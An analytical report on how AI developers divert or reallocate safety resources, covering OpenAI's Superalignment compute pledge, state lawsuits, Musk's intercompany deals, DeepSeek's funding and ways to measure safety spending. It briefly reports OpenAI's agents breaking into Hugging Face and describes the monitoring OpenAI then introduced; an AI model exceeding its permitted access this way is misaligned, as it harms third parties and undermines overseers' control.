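The mining result looks the most relevant to AI in 2026. Anthropic has plenty of cash and more demand than it can serve, so it resembles a mine during a price boom much more than a factory that can't pay its lenders. Its safety work is therefore at risk more because it displaces revenue than because money is short. If demand fell, the findings on debt and cash would matter more.

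The results on profit targets probably apply to AI developers to some extent. Now that Anthropic is listed, missing a forecast would be costly for its staff and founders. If Caskey and Ozel are right, safety is most at risk in a quarter when delaying a model or cutting a training programme would decide whether the company reaches its forecast. OpenAI will avoid this pressure while it stays private.

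Rose found that profits had no clear effect on accidents at the largest airlines, but the FAA's close supervision may have caused that result. No AI regulator has a comparable record, so the finding may not apply to Alphabet and Meta, even though they can easily afford their safety budgets.

None of these percentages should be applied to AI developers. A 5.6% rise in workplace injuries can't be used to estimate how much a given amount of debt would increase the chance of an AI disaster. Most of the studies also measure harm to employees, who can demand higher pay for dangerous work or complain to a union. People outside the company whom an AI model might harm can't do either, so an owner under financial pressure may find it easier to cut the safety work that protects them.

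The comparison between nursing homes and nuclear plants suggests that owners would first cut the safety work that customers can't easily see. Even an owner who cares only about profit has a reason to pay for making a model reliable, because customers notice reliability. But they can't easily tell whether the developer has thoroughly tested the model for its ability to help with a biological weapon. As in the nursing homes, an owner could cut back on that testing for years without losing much revenue.

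## How safety resources are redirected inside a company

A developer can take resources away from safety without cutting a budget or announcing anything. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for limited computing power, money and skilled researchers. According to The Indian Express, the company also said the returns on its safety investments are unclear, and it did not disclose how much it spends on safety research. Anthropic expects the supply of computing power to limit its growth more than demand will. If it can't buy more chips, any extra chips for safety have to come from another team, even though the company has large cash reserves.

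Anthropic confirmed in its prospectus that the trade-off exists even at a developer whose founders no one can outvote. It was not admitting that it had ever given its safety researchers too few resources, since companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against lawsuits.

### Losing resources without a budget cut

Suppose a safety team has 500 chips of its own and wants to run an experiment that needs 2,000 chips for a week. If managers lend it another 1,500, the experiment takes one week. If product teams get priority for spare chips, the experiment takes four weeks, or the team runs a smaller one. The team's budget is the same either way. But if the company releases the model in the third week, the four-week experiment finishes too late to affect the release.

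A safety budget can also stay fixed while the company grows. A budget of $100 million is 10% of total spending at a company that spends $1 billion, but only 2% once the company spends $5 billion. To keep its 10% share, the safety team would need $500 million.

The team may not need to keep its share of spending as the company's total grows. In the safety-budget model above, the best budget depends on how much a disaster would cost the company, not on its total spending. If the extra $4 billion pays for models that could make a disaster five times as costly, the best budget rises by $1.61 billion, but it stays the same if the money pays for offices and advertising. A falling share is therefore most worrying when the new money goes into more capable models.

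Reassigning staff doesn't change the payroll or the number of employees. Ten safety researchers who join a product group might continue the same work. But if they spend half their time on product features, the company has lost the equivalent of five full-time safety researchers, though their job titles may not have changed.

Shorter testing is also hard to see from outside, because the company can truthfully say it tested the model. If each week of testing uncovered half of the remaining dangerous behaviours, six weeks would leave 1.6% undiscovered and two weeks would leave 25%. Real tests are less regular, but the last weeks before a release are often when testers have a finished model.

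Finally, a company can change what it counts as safety spending. For example, a company might spend $50 million on research into controlling future models and $150 million on security and content filters, but count only the research as safety. If it starts counting both, its reported safety spending rises from $50 million to $200 million. It could then halve the research and still report $175 million, more than three times the original figure.

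Most of these changes don't break a promise, so they are reallocation rather than diversion. OpenAI's case is unusual because the company had publicly promised a specific amount.

### The 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and the team would study how to align systems much smarter than humans. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

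OpenAI's announcement did not make it entirely clear who would get the compute. It opened by introducing the team and dedicating the compute to "this effort", but later dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said OpenAI expected "many teams to contribute". The new team's work would be in addition to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. The announcement is best read as allowing other teams to use some of the 20%, but only for work on superintelligence alignment.

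The words "secured to date" fixed the base at July 2023, so chips that OpenAI secured later did not count, though chips that a supplier had promised by then but not yet delivered might have. The timing was even less clear. A source quoted in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

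The table applies these readings to an imaginary company that had 100,000 chips when it made the pledge. A chip-year is one chip running for one year.

| Reading of the pledge | Chips in the first year | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original chips every year | 20,000 | 80,000 chip-years |
| 5% of the original chips every year | 5,000 | 20,000 chip-years |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 20,000 chip-years |
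| 20% of all chips, if the total doubles every year | 20,000 | 300,000 chip-years |

The last reading contradicts the words "secured to date", but the mistake is easy to make. In a July 2024 letter asking about the pledge, five US senators described it as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources and omitted "secured to date" (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024).

With a fixed base, the longer a growing company waits, the smaller the share of its compute it needs to keep the pledge. If the imaginary company has 800,000 chips in the fourth year, it can supply the whole 20,000 chip-years with 2.5% of that year's compute. This would satisfy the pledge's wording but not its purpose, because OpenAI wanted to solve the main technical problems within the same four years, and researchers would have none of the pledged compute for the first three.

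### Refused requests and a dissolved team

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects between OpenAI's quarterly compute budget reviews, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's requests for comment.

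The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a less powerful model to control a more powerful one, but one source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in OpenAI or both. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back vested equity from former employees who criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never done this and was changing the paperwork. Still, the agreements gave people with the most direct knowledge of safety resources a financial reason to keep quiet, so other refusals may have gone unreported.

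TechCrunch separately reported that the team never received the promised compute, according to TheBlaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*. The two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, but Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. He and Sutskever left OpenAI within days of each other in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind", that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

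OpenAI told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. The company said it was integrating their work more deeply into its other research, a change it had begun weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). John Schulman, another co-founder, would lead research on the risks of more powerful models, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Dissolves Its Existential AI Risk Team*, which cited Wired.

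Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". In a longer reply, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. They also put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theories about controlling future ones. Neither disputed what Leike had said about compute.

### How the pledge changed

The senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise of 20% over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Altman posted on 1 August 2024 that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV. Neither statement included a figure for the compute that safety teams had received so far.

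Altman's 2024 wording was broader than the original promise. In 2023 OpenAI had promised compute for work on superintelligence, in addition to its safety work on current models. Under the new wording, the work on current models could count towards the 20%. If that work already used 10% of the relevant compute, OpenAI would be halfway to its target without giving any team more. The 2023 promise did not commit the 20% to safety work of every kind, although OpenAI can fairly point out that it had mentioned many teams from the start.

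The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the most lenient reading of its pledge. It does not appear to have published a running total.

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, accusing them of ignoring safety warnings and putting children at risk, as Fortune (2026) reported. The state also alleges that OpenAI devoted only 1% to 2% of its computing power to the superintelligence problem, and that researchers had to use older, less powerful chips, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. These figures are unproven, and Florida may have taken them from press reports. If they are right, they resemble the early years in the third row of the table. They would show that the team received very little computing power, but not necessarily that OpenAI broke the literal terms of its pledge.

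### OpenAI's safety teams since 2024

By August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the safety of highly capable future AI had left, according to a former researcher quoted in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). In October, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. The main reason Brundage gave was that he would have more freedom outside the company, so his departure is not good evidence of a fight over resources.

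OpenAI has since disbanded its mission alignment team as well and moved the team's seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". The team promoted OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, which is broader than safety research. Disbanding it probably had little effect on how much testing OpenAI did, but it left the company with one fewer group focused on the mission.

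Resources have also moved towards safety. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to compute costs. Detectors that use little compute examine a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to AI agents for closer study.

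This figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explained that monitoring adds 20% to the compute used by the work being monitored, and that the percentage varies with the type of work. If the monitored work used 30% of OpenAI's chips, the monitoring would require another 6%. That could still be a large amount of compute, but the monitoring helps protect OpenAI from its own agents, whereas the Superalignment team's research had a less immediate benefit for the company.

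On 16 November 2026, California also sued OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleged that OpenAI had knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI had earlier said it was "investing significantly more" to intervene faster when models misbehave. A company spokesperson said the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

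OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the same day, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as outside groups that will work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get access to source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it. Their assignments cover model behaviour and the quality of safeguards, so they may not find out whether a safety team is waiting for chips.

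### Shorter tests and disputed safeguards

According to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024), the Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI employees had warned of rushed safety tests on the company's latest model. The Decoder identified the model as GPT-4o. In his letter to the senators, Kwon wrote that OpenAI was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process". Both accounts could be true, because a company can run every test on its list and still leave too little time to investigate a strange result or fix the problems testers find.

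OpenAI and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, disagreed over whether one of OpenAI's safety promises applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project said this should have triggered specific safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which OpenAI did not appear to have put in place. OpenAI replied that its policy required those safeguards only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, which it believed the model couldn't do. It said the model had completed its full testing process, but admitted that the policy's wording was "ambiguous".

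The case shows how an ambiguous promise can save a developer work, because the developer decides what the promise meant when it is time to keep it. OpenAI's interpretation may have been reasonable, but the company also had a commercial reason to prefer it. The case isn't evidence that OpenAI moved money or staff away from safety.

Google and Meta have also spread the members of safety and responsibility teams across other parts of each company. Axios reported that the companies argue safety work should happen everywhere instead of in one isolated team. Critics reply that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. A researcher inside a product group may catch a problem earlier than a separate team would. But if the group's manager needs to meet a launch date, that researcher may have nobody senior to appeal to.

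### What caused the shortfall

Leike's statement and accounts from Kahn's sources are good evidence that, in its first ten months, the Superalignment team received far less than 20% of the July 2023 compute, but the evidence that an owner's financial interest caused this is much weaker.

OpenAI's controlling owner at the time was a nonprofit, and Altman had said he owned no equity, so the standard theory of an owner with a small stake fits this case poorly. Financial pressure could still have come from employees with equity or from Microsoft.

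The timing gives this idea some support. Five of Kahn's sources said access to compute got worse after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023. The episode also showed how much power employees and Microsoft had. But Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never returned to work afterwards, and the sources said he was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortages had existed from the beginning. Internal politics could explain the pattern about as well as financial incentives.

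Chip scarcity must have played some part, because managers don't need to refuse requests when there are enough chips for everyone. But it can't fully explain why this team got so much less than it was promised, because OpenAI had promised a share of compute it had already secured, and reserving a share is meant to protect it when chips are scarce. Late deliveries might excuse some of the gap. It would help to know whether managers refused other long-term research teams as often, but OpenAI hasn't published records of who asked for chips and who got them.

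A disagreement about the value of the research is a more convincing explanation. Leike said that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities (Fortune, 2024). Altman and Brockman's reply also suggests that they expected more from testing current models than from the team's approach. They could have moved the compute solely because they sincerely believed this. However, testing current models also helps OpenAI sell them, so the company's commercial interest favored the same decision.

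Reorganisation explains the least, because the team had been short of compute for months and OpenAI said the reorganisation had begun only weeks before May 2024. The 25 researchers could have continued their work elsewhere after that, perhaps with better access to chips.

Competition could also have caused the shortfall, even if no owner acted selfishly. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, lists "safety skimping due to intense competition" among the industry's structural problems. Anthropic's warning to investors about competing uses of compute is consistent with this. If competition was the main cause at OpenAI, a different owner would have faced the same rivals and might well have refused many of the same requests.

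## How resources move between companies with the same owner

The chips that OpenAI's managers refused to give the Superalignment team stayed inside OpenAI. Someone who controls several companies can also move resources between them, so that one company's shareholders gain what another's lose.

Suppose an owner controls company A with 15% of its shares and company B with 50%, and moves $100 million from A to B. The owner loses $15 million through A and gains $50 million through B, a net gain of $35 million. A's other shareholders lose $85 million, and B's other shareholders gain $50 million.

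If an owner holds a fraction a of company A and b of company B, moving an amount T from A to B earns the owner (b − a) × T. When b is larger than a, the owner loses money by moving resources from B to A. The owner can profit from a transfer from A to B even if much of the money is lost to fees and delays. For example, if a is 30% of b and $100 million leaves A, the owner profits as long as B receives more than $30 million.

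If A is the AI developer, it has $100 million less to spend on everything, including safety tests. If B is the developer, it could afford more tests than before.

### Ways to move value

An owner who controls two companies, A and B, can set the price of a sale between them. If A pays B $120 million for batteries that cost $100 million elsewhere, B gains $20 million. A lease works the same way but is harder for outsiders to check, because a fair rent depends on interest rates and how fast the equipment loses value.

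Loans at below-market rates can transfer just as much money. If A lends B $1 billion at 4% when a bank would charge 9%, B saves $50 million a year at A's expense. A can also guarantee B's debts, which means promising to pay them if B can't. If there is a 5% chance that A will have to pay $1 billion, the guarantee costs A $50 million on average, though A will probably never pay anything.

Companies can also share staff. If A lends B fifty engineers who each earn $400,000 a year, six months of their pay costs A $10 million. B might reimburse A, but A still loses the work they would have done. Likewise, a company that gives up its place in the queue for scarce chips can get all its money back and still lose months of work.

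Finally, an owner can start a promising new business in B when A could have pursued it. If the business will be worth $10 billion, the owner in the example is $3.5 billion better off starting it in B.

### The Nvidia chips reserved for Tesla

In June 2024, CNBC reported that Musk had told Nvidia to send X and xAI thousands of AI chips reserved for Tesla. Electrek (2024) quoted a December 2023 Nvidia memo about redirecting 12,000 H100 chips from Tesla to X. In exchange, Tesla would receive 12,000 chips that X had ordered for January and June. *Emails Show Elon Musk Diverted a $500 Million Shipment of Nvidia Chips* (Altchek, 2024) reported that the redirected chips were worth about $500 million and that the change could delay Tesla's self-driving cars and humanoid robots.

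Musk replied that Tesla "had no place to send the Nvidia chips to turn them on", Data Center Dynamics reported. He said the chips would have sat in a warehouse, and that an almost finished extension of Tesla's Texas factory would house 50,000 H100s for training its driving software.

Because the companies swapped deliveries, Tesla lost at most the use of the chips until the replacements arrived, not $500 million. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, the use of 12,000 chips is worth about $26 million a month. If Musk was right that Tesla lacked space for the chips, Tesla lost no computing and X got its chips months earlier. Even then, an unrelated company would probably have charged X for a place in the queue while H100s were scarce. It isn't publicly known whether Tesla charged X.

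Nvidia's staff also thought that Musk's comments on an April 2024 earnings call about the company's chip spending conflicted with Tesla's bookings. Investors who relied on those comments would have struggled to tell what Tesla had given up. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited CNBC's report in a letter to Tesla's board about Musk's conflicts of interest.

### The Tesla shareholders' lawsuits

Three groups of Tesla shareholders filed derivative suits against Musk and Tesla's directors in Delaware in 2024, meaning they sued on the company's behalf and any damages would go to the company. The law firm Fenwick lists the allegations as insider trading, taking business opportunities related to xAI, misappropriating assets and failures of oversight. The shareholders claim Musk redirected Tesla's money and staff to xAI and X, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Scores Major Win as Delaware Court Tosses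 Massive Tesla Lawsuits* (2026).

No court has decided whether these claims are true. The shareholders sued after Tesla proposed moving its legal home to Texas but before the move took effect, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Chancery Rejects “Race to the Courthouse” in Enforcing Texas Exclusive Forum* (2026). Tesla's new bylaws require shareholders to bring such suits in a Texas court, so the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed all three suits on 13 April 2026. The judge noted that the shareholders did not claim anyone had misled Tesla's stockholders about the new rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move*.

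The shareholders appealed in May. In September they asked the Delaware Supreme Court to keep the cases in the state (Corso, 2026, *Tesla Investors Press Del. High Court To Keep Cases In State*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

If they lose, they may find it hard to bring a new suit in Texas. On 2 October 2026, a Texas court dismissed a suit against the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. *Coinbase Ruling Showcases A Texas Reincorporation Benefit* (Cooper, Hanft and Talarides, 2026) reports that the court held that Texas law decides who may sue on behalf of a Texas company, even over events from when the company was incorporated in Delaware. Texas lets listed companies set a minimum shareholding for such suits, and SpaceX requires 3%, so a pension fund with a small stake might be unable to sue.

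Musk's ownership stakes alone can't show why he founded xAI as a separate company. He has complained that he has too few votes at Tesla, so he may have wanted more control over xAI, whether or not he expected to make more money that way.

### The mergers of X, xAI and SpaceX

Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller when xAI acquired X on 28 March 2025 and when SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. He said the first deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting debt. According to press reports, the second valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion.

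At those prices, xAI's shareholders received a fifth of the combined company. Suppose, for illustration, that xAI was worth only $150 billion. A fifth of the combined $1.15 trillion is $230 billion, so xAI's shareholders would have gained $80 billion at the expense of SpaceX's. An owner with 40% of SpaceX and 50% of xAI would have gained a net $8 billion, while SpaceX's other shareholders would have lost $48 billion. If xAI was worth more than $250 billion, SpaceX's shareholders gained instead.

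Nobody has shown that either price was unfair, and SpaceX's accounts do not show whether the prices were fair. SpaceX treated both mergers as deals between companies under common control and restated its past accounts to include xAI and X. Under the accounting rules for such mergers, companies carry over the old book values, so the rules do not require an independent estimate of what xAI was worth.

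The second merger also removed a reason for tunnelling. Musk now has the same stake in the rocket business as in Grok, so he neither gains nor loses as a shareholder when SpaceX moves a dollar from one to the other.

SpaceX can use money from its satellite internet business, Starlink, to pay for AI. In 2025, Starlink had an adjusted profit of $7.1 billion, while the AI business had an adjusted loss of $1.2 billion, according to Semafor. The AI business accounted for $12.7 billion of the group's $20.7 billion in capital investment but only $3.2 billion of its $18.7 billion in revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

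The 2025 figures combine companies that were still separate that year, so they don't show that Starlink paid for xAI's data centres. Since the merger, SpaceX investors have owned both businesses and shared the cost of the AI spending in proportion to their shares. People who bought shares in the public offering could read about this reallocation before buying.

### Batteries, trucks and leased chips

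SpaceX still does business with companies in which Musk or its directors have different stakes. The table shows the main deals in its June 2026 prospectus, with details from news reports on the original filing.

| Deal | Amount | Did SpaceX say the terms match those for outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's purchases from Tesla, mainly Megapack batteries | $506 million in 2025; $303 million in January–April 2026 | No |
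| SpaceX's own purchases from Tesla, mainly Cybertrucks | $147 million in 2025; $4 million in January–April 2026 | Yes |
| xAI's equipment leases from Valor | About $20.2 billion over the life of three leases | No |
| Rent, security, tunnels and aircraft services from Musk or his private companies | About $13 million in 2025 | No |

SpaceX's own purchases from Tesla were only $4 million in 2024. Most of the increase after that came from $131 million of Cybertrucks, Tesla's electric pickup trucks. SpaceX paid the suggested retail price, at which $131 million would buy more than 1,000 trucks, according to a Reuters report in The Irish Times.

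A customer buying that many trucks might expect a discount. If 10% was available, SpaceX overpaid by about $13 million. Musk would bear about $5.2 million of this through his 40% of SpaceX and recover only $2.6 million through his roughly 20% of Tesla. As a shareholder, he therefore has a reason to have SpaceX underpay Tesla. He might still have wanted to support Tesla's sales. SpaceX's loss would also be much larger if it had no use for the trucks.

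The Megapacks are easier to explain, since large data centres need batteries to smooth their power supply and Tesla is an established maker. But SpaceX's assurance that its terms are "no less favorable" than those for outsiders covers only its own agreements with Tesla, not xAI's.

The leases involve far more money. Antonio Gracias, the founder and chief executive of the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, sits on SpaceX's board. Valor leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary, and the payments came to $885 million in 2025 and $1.92 billion in the first four months of 2026. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments, so Valor can collect from the rest of the group if the AI business can't pay.

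Robert Willens, an accounting expert at Columbia Business School, noticed that SpaceX gave no assurance about the Valor terms. "They know how to say it when they want to say it," he told Fortune (2026), and he said the terms might be worse than an unrelated company would have offered. The missing assurance is a reason to ask about the price, but it doesn't show that xAI overpaid.

Some of the leases are a form of borrowing. In a sale-leaseback, a company sells its equipment and rents it back. If the seller keeps too much control of the equipment, accountants call the deal a "failed" sale-leaseback and record a loan. SpaceX had to record billions of dollars of debt this way, according to The Irish Times, so it would be useful to know what interest rate Valor charges.

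SpaceX's description of the leases gives the total payments but not the price of the equipment. Suppose the equipment under one lease cost $5 billion and xAI pays $6.6 billion for it in five equal yearly payments. The interest rate would be about 10%. If another lender would have charged 8%, xAI would overpay by roughly $330 million.

Musk would bear about $130 million of such an overcharge. Gracias controls a 4% economic stake in SpaceX through various funds, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gracias’ Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026). Those funds would bear about $13 million, while Valor and its investors would collect the full $330 million. Unless Musk has money in the Valor funds that own the equipment, he would lose money on an overcharge that benefits an ally. The conflict of interest is therefore mainly Gracias's, although a director who relies on a large contract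 may also be less willing to challenge Musk.

Future projects could move more value than the trucks did. Tesla and SpaceX are planning a chip factory called Terafab and an AI software project called Macrohard. Electrek (2026) found that the companies had not yet agreed on financial terms, ownership of the inventions, or any binding commitments. If Tesla's engineers do most of the work and SpaceX keeps the rights, Tesla's shareholders could lose a great deal even if neither company overpays for anything.

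### Renting chips to a rival

SpaceX's prospectus described a deal to rent computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. The companies then enlarged the deal. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's later prospectus put the total at up to $120.5 billion, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026.

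Anthropic's rent payments to SpaceX aren't tunnelling, because Musk does not control Anthropic. Each company had a reason to bargain for a good price, and all of SpaceX's shareholders benefit from the rent. At the full rate, the rent is about $37 billion a year, nearly 12 times the AI business's 2025 revenue.

SpaceX probably expects to earn less from using this capacity for Grok than the $3.1 billion a month it receives in rent, since otherwise it would have little reason to rent the chips to a competitor. It may have built more capacity than its researchers could use. The rent could also pay for new chips, since a year's rent of about $37 billion is almost three times what the AI business invested in 2025.

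Either way, xAI's researchers can't use chips that Anthropic is renting, and this could hurt safety research more than other work. When a data centre has idle chips, a manager can lend 1,000 of them to a safety team at almost no cost. If a customer would pay $3 an hour for each chip, the same loan costs the company about $26 million a year in lost rent. OpenAI's Superalignment team relied on spare chips like these for new projects.

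The effect on the whole industry could be the opposite. If Anthropic used 5% of the rented chips for safety and xAI would have used 1%, each 100,000 chips rented would add 4,000 chips to the industry's safety work. Neither company has published such a percentage, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

### The case for these deals

Musk can move chips between his companies much faster than two unrelated companies could negotiate an exchange. If Tesla really had nowhere to plug in its H100s, a month of bargaining would have wasted $26 million of computing. Buying from a sister company can also avoid a long search for a supplier. Similarly, xAI may have found few lenders willing to finance $20 billion of equipment as quickly as Valor did.

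A deal can also be fair when the owner has a stake in both companies. In 2016, Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar-panel company in which Musk had invested, for $2.6 billion. Shareholders sued, alleging that Musk had used Tesla's money to rescue his investment. The judge found that Musk was more involved in the deal than he should have been but that Tesla paid a fair price, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Rules for Elon Musk in $13 Billion Lawsuit Over Tesla-SolarCity Deal* (2022). Teslarati reported that the Delaware Supreme Court found some errors in the judge's analysis but agreed that the price was fair.

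Tesla's shareholders have gained on paper from one of the newer deals. Tesla invested $2 billion in early 2026 and received nearly 19 million SpaceX shares, which were worth about $2.56 billion at the offer price of $135.

An owner may also move resources to save a weak company, which economists call propping. Suppose a company needs $10 million to survive and would then be worth $50 million to its shareholders. An owner with a 15% stake would gain only $7.5 million from the rescue, so they wouldn't pay for it alone. If the owner also expects $5 million of private benefits from keeping control, the rescue becomes worthwhile, and the other shareholders gain $42.5 million. Those private benefits might include later tunnelling.

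The argument is strongest when owners use their own money. If the $10 million comes from another listed company, the rescue is propping for one company's shareholders and tunnelling for the other's. The dispute over SolarCity was about this kind of transfer, and it was resolved on the basis that the price was fair, so Tesla had received something worth what it paid.

### Is there evidence that safety resources moved?

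No public source shows that Musk has moved safety money, safety researchers or computing power reserved for safety from one of his companies to another. The Nvidia chips were for Tesla's driving software. Delays to that software could affect road safety, but nobody has shown that the swap caused any. The lawsuits allege that Tesla's resources went to xAI and X, which would have given xAI more resources that it could spend on safety.

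xAI does not appear to have published what it spends on safety in money, chips or staff time. The $12.7 billion of capital investment can't fill the gap, because the same data centre can train a model one week and test it the next. Without a starting figure, outsiders could not tell whether xAI's safety spending fell after the mergers or the Anthropic rental.

The deals that could take money out of xAI are its purchases from Tesla and the Valor leases. If all three leases carried the overcharge in the example above, xAI would lose about $200 million a year. If it would otherwise have spent 2% of that money on safety, its safety budget would shrink by $4 million. Moving one percentage point of $12.7 billion away from safety would shrink it by $127 million. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that Musk's decisions about priorities inside xAI affect its safety budget far more than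 any overpayment to suppliers.

### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which uses AI to trade shares. High-Flyer had already built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, so DeepSeek did not need to raise money for hardware at the start. That year, Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that venture capital funds wanted quick products and a way to cash out, which did not suit a company that put research first.

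Liang had little to gain from tunnelling if his stakes in the two businesses were similar. If he owned 80% of High-Flyer's management company as well as his roughly 84% of DeepSeek, moving $100 million to DeepSeek would earn him only $4 million, compared with $35 million for the owner in the first example. High-Flyer's other owners would lose $20 million, though some might have supported the plan.

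As a hedge fund manager, High-Flyer earns fees for investing its clients' money and can spend those fees as it likes. Its clients, unlike its owners, have no claim on the fees, so they lost nothing if High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek out of its fees. Charging the clients' funds for chips that mainly served DeepSeek would have been tunnelling, but there is no public evidence that High-Flyer did this.

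This funding gave DeepSeek more freedom than most developers have to run long safety tests, because it had no outside investors demanding a release and little need for early revenue. Yet the Future of Life Institute gave it an F in its July 2025 safety index, below xAI's D. The grades measure practices and disclosure more than spending, but they suggest that funding without pressure for quick returns does little for safety unless the owner wants to spend it on safety.

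Like the workplaces in Cohn and Wardlaw's oil-price test, DeepSeek depended on cash from an unrelated business, High-Flyer. A bad year of trading there could have reduced DeepSeek's budget even if its research was going well.

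## How to measure what a developer spends on safety

The most useful starting figure for xAI or any other developer would be the safety share, which is safety spending divided by a stated total, such as all the computing power the company uses for research. A developer can calculate this share in money, computing power or staff time, and the results for the same company can differ widely.

### Money, compute and staff

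Measuring in money captures every kind of safety spending, from salaries and chips to fees for outside testers. But company accounts don't normally have a line for safety, so someone has to decide how much of each shared cost to count. Pay rises also distort comparisons over time. If competition for researchers doubles their salaries, the wage bill for safety doubles even if they work the same hours.

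Compute is easier to count, because data centres can log the jobs that run on their chips. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). But counting compute leaves out staff. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure in 2025, so even a perfect count would have covered only 58% of its costs.

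Staff time captures work that needs few chips, such as designing a test or reading a model's answers, but it is becoming a worse measure as AI does more of the research. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. If 20 safety researchers direct 200 agents while 20 product engineers direct 2,000, the two teams have the same headcount but very different amounts of AI help. Measuring compute would show the difference, since the agents run on chips.

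None of these measures includes the revenue a developer gives up by waiting. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei responded to a critic who questioned Anthropic's record by listing costly decisions, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological content very aggressively. A long delay could cost a developer more than a year of safety research does, but it wouldn't appear in the safety budget.

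### Research that needs people more than chips

The share of compute used for safety understates safety spending if safety researchers use fewer chips per person than their colleagues do. Anthropic acknowledges that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

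labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI as well as by people. Doubling compute alone raises progress by 37%, while doubling both compute and labour doubles it. Tadepalli explains that researchers need chips to test their ideas, and chips are wasted if nobody has an idea worth testing. To get the most progress for its money, a company would spend 45% of its research budget on compute.

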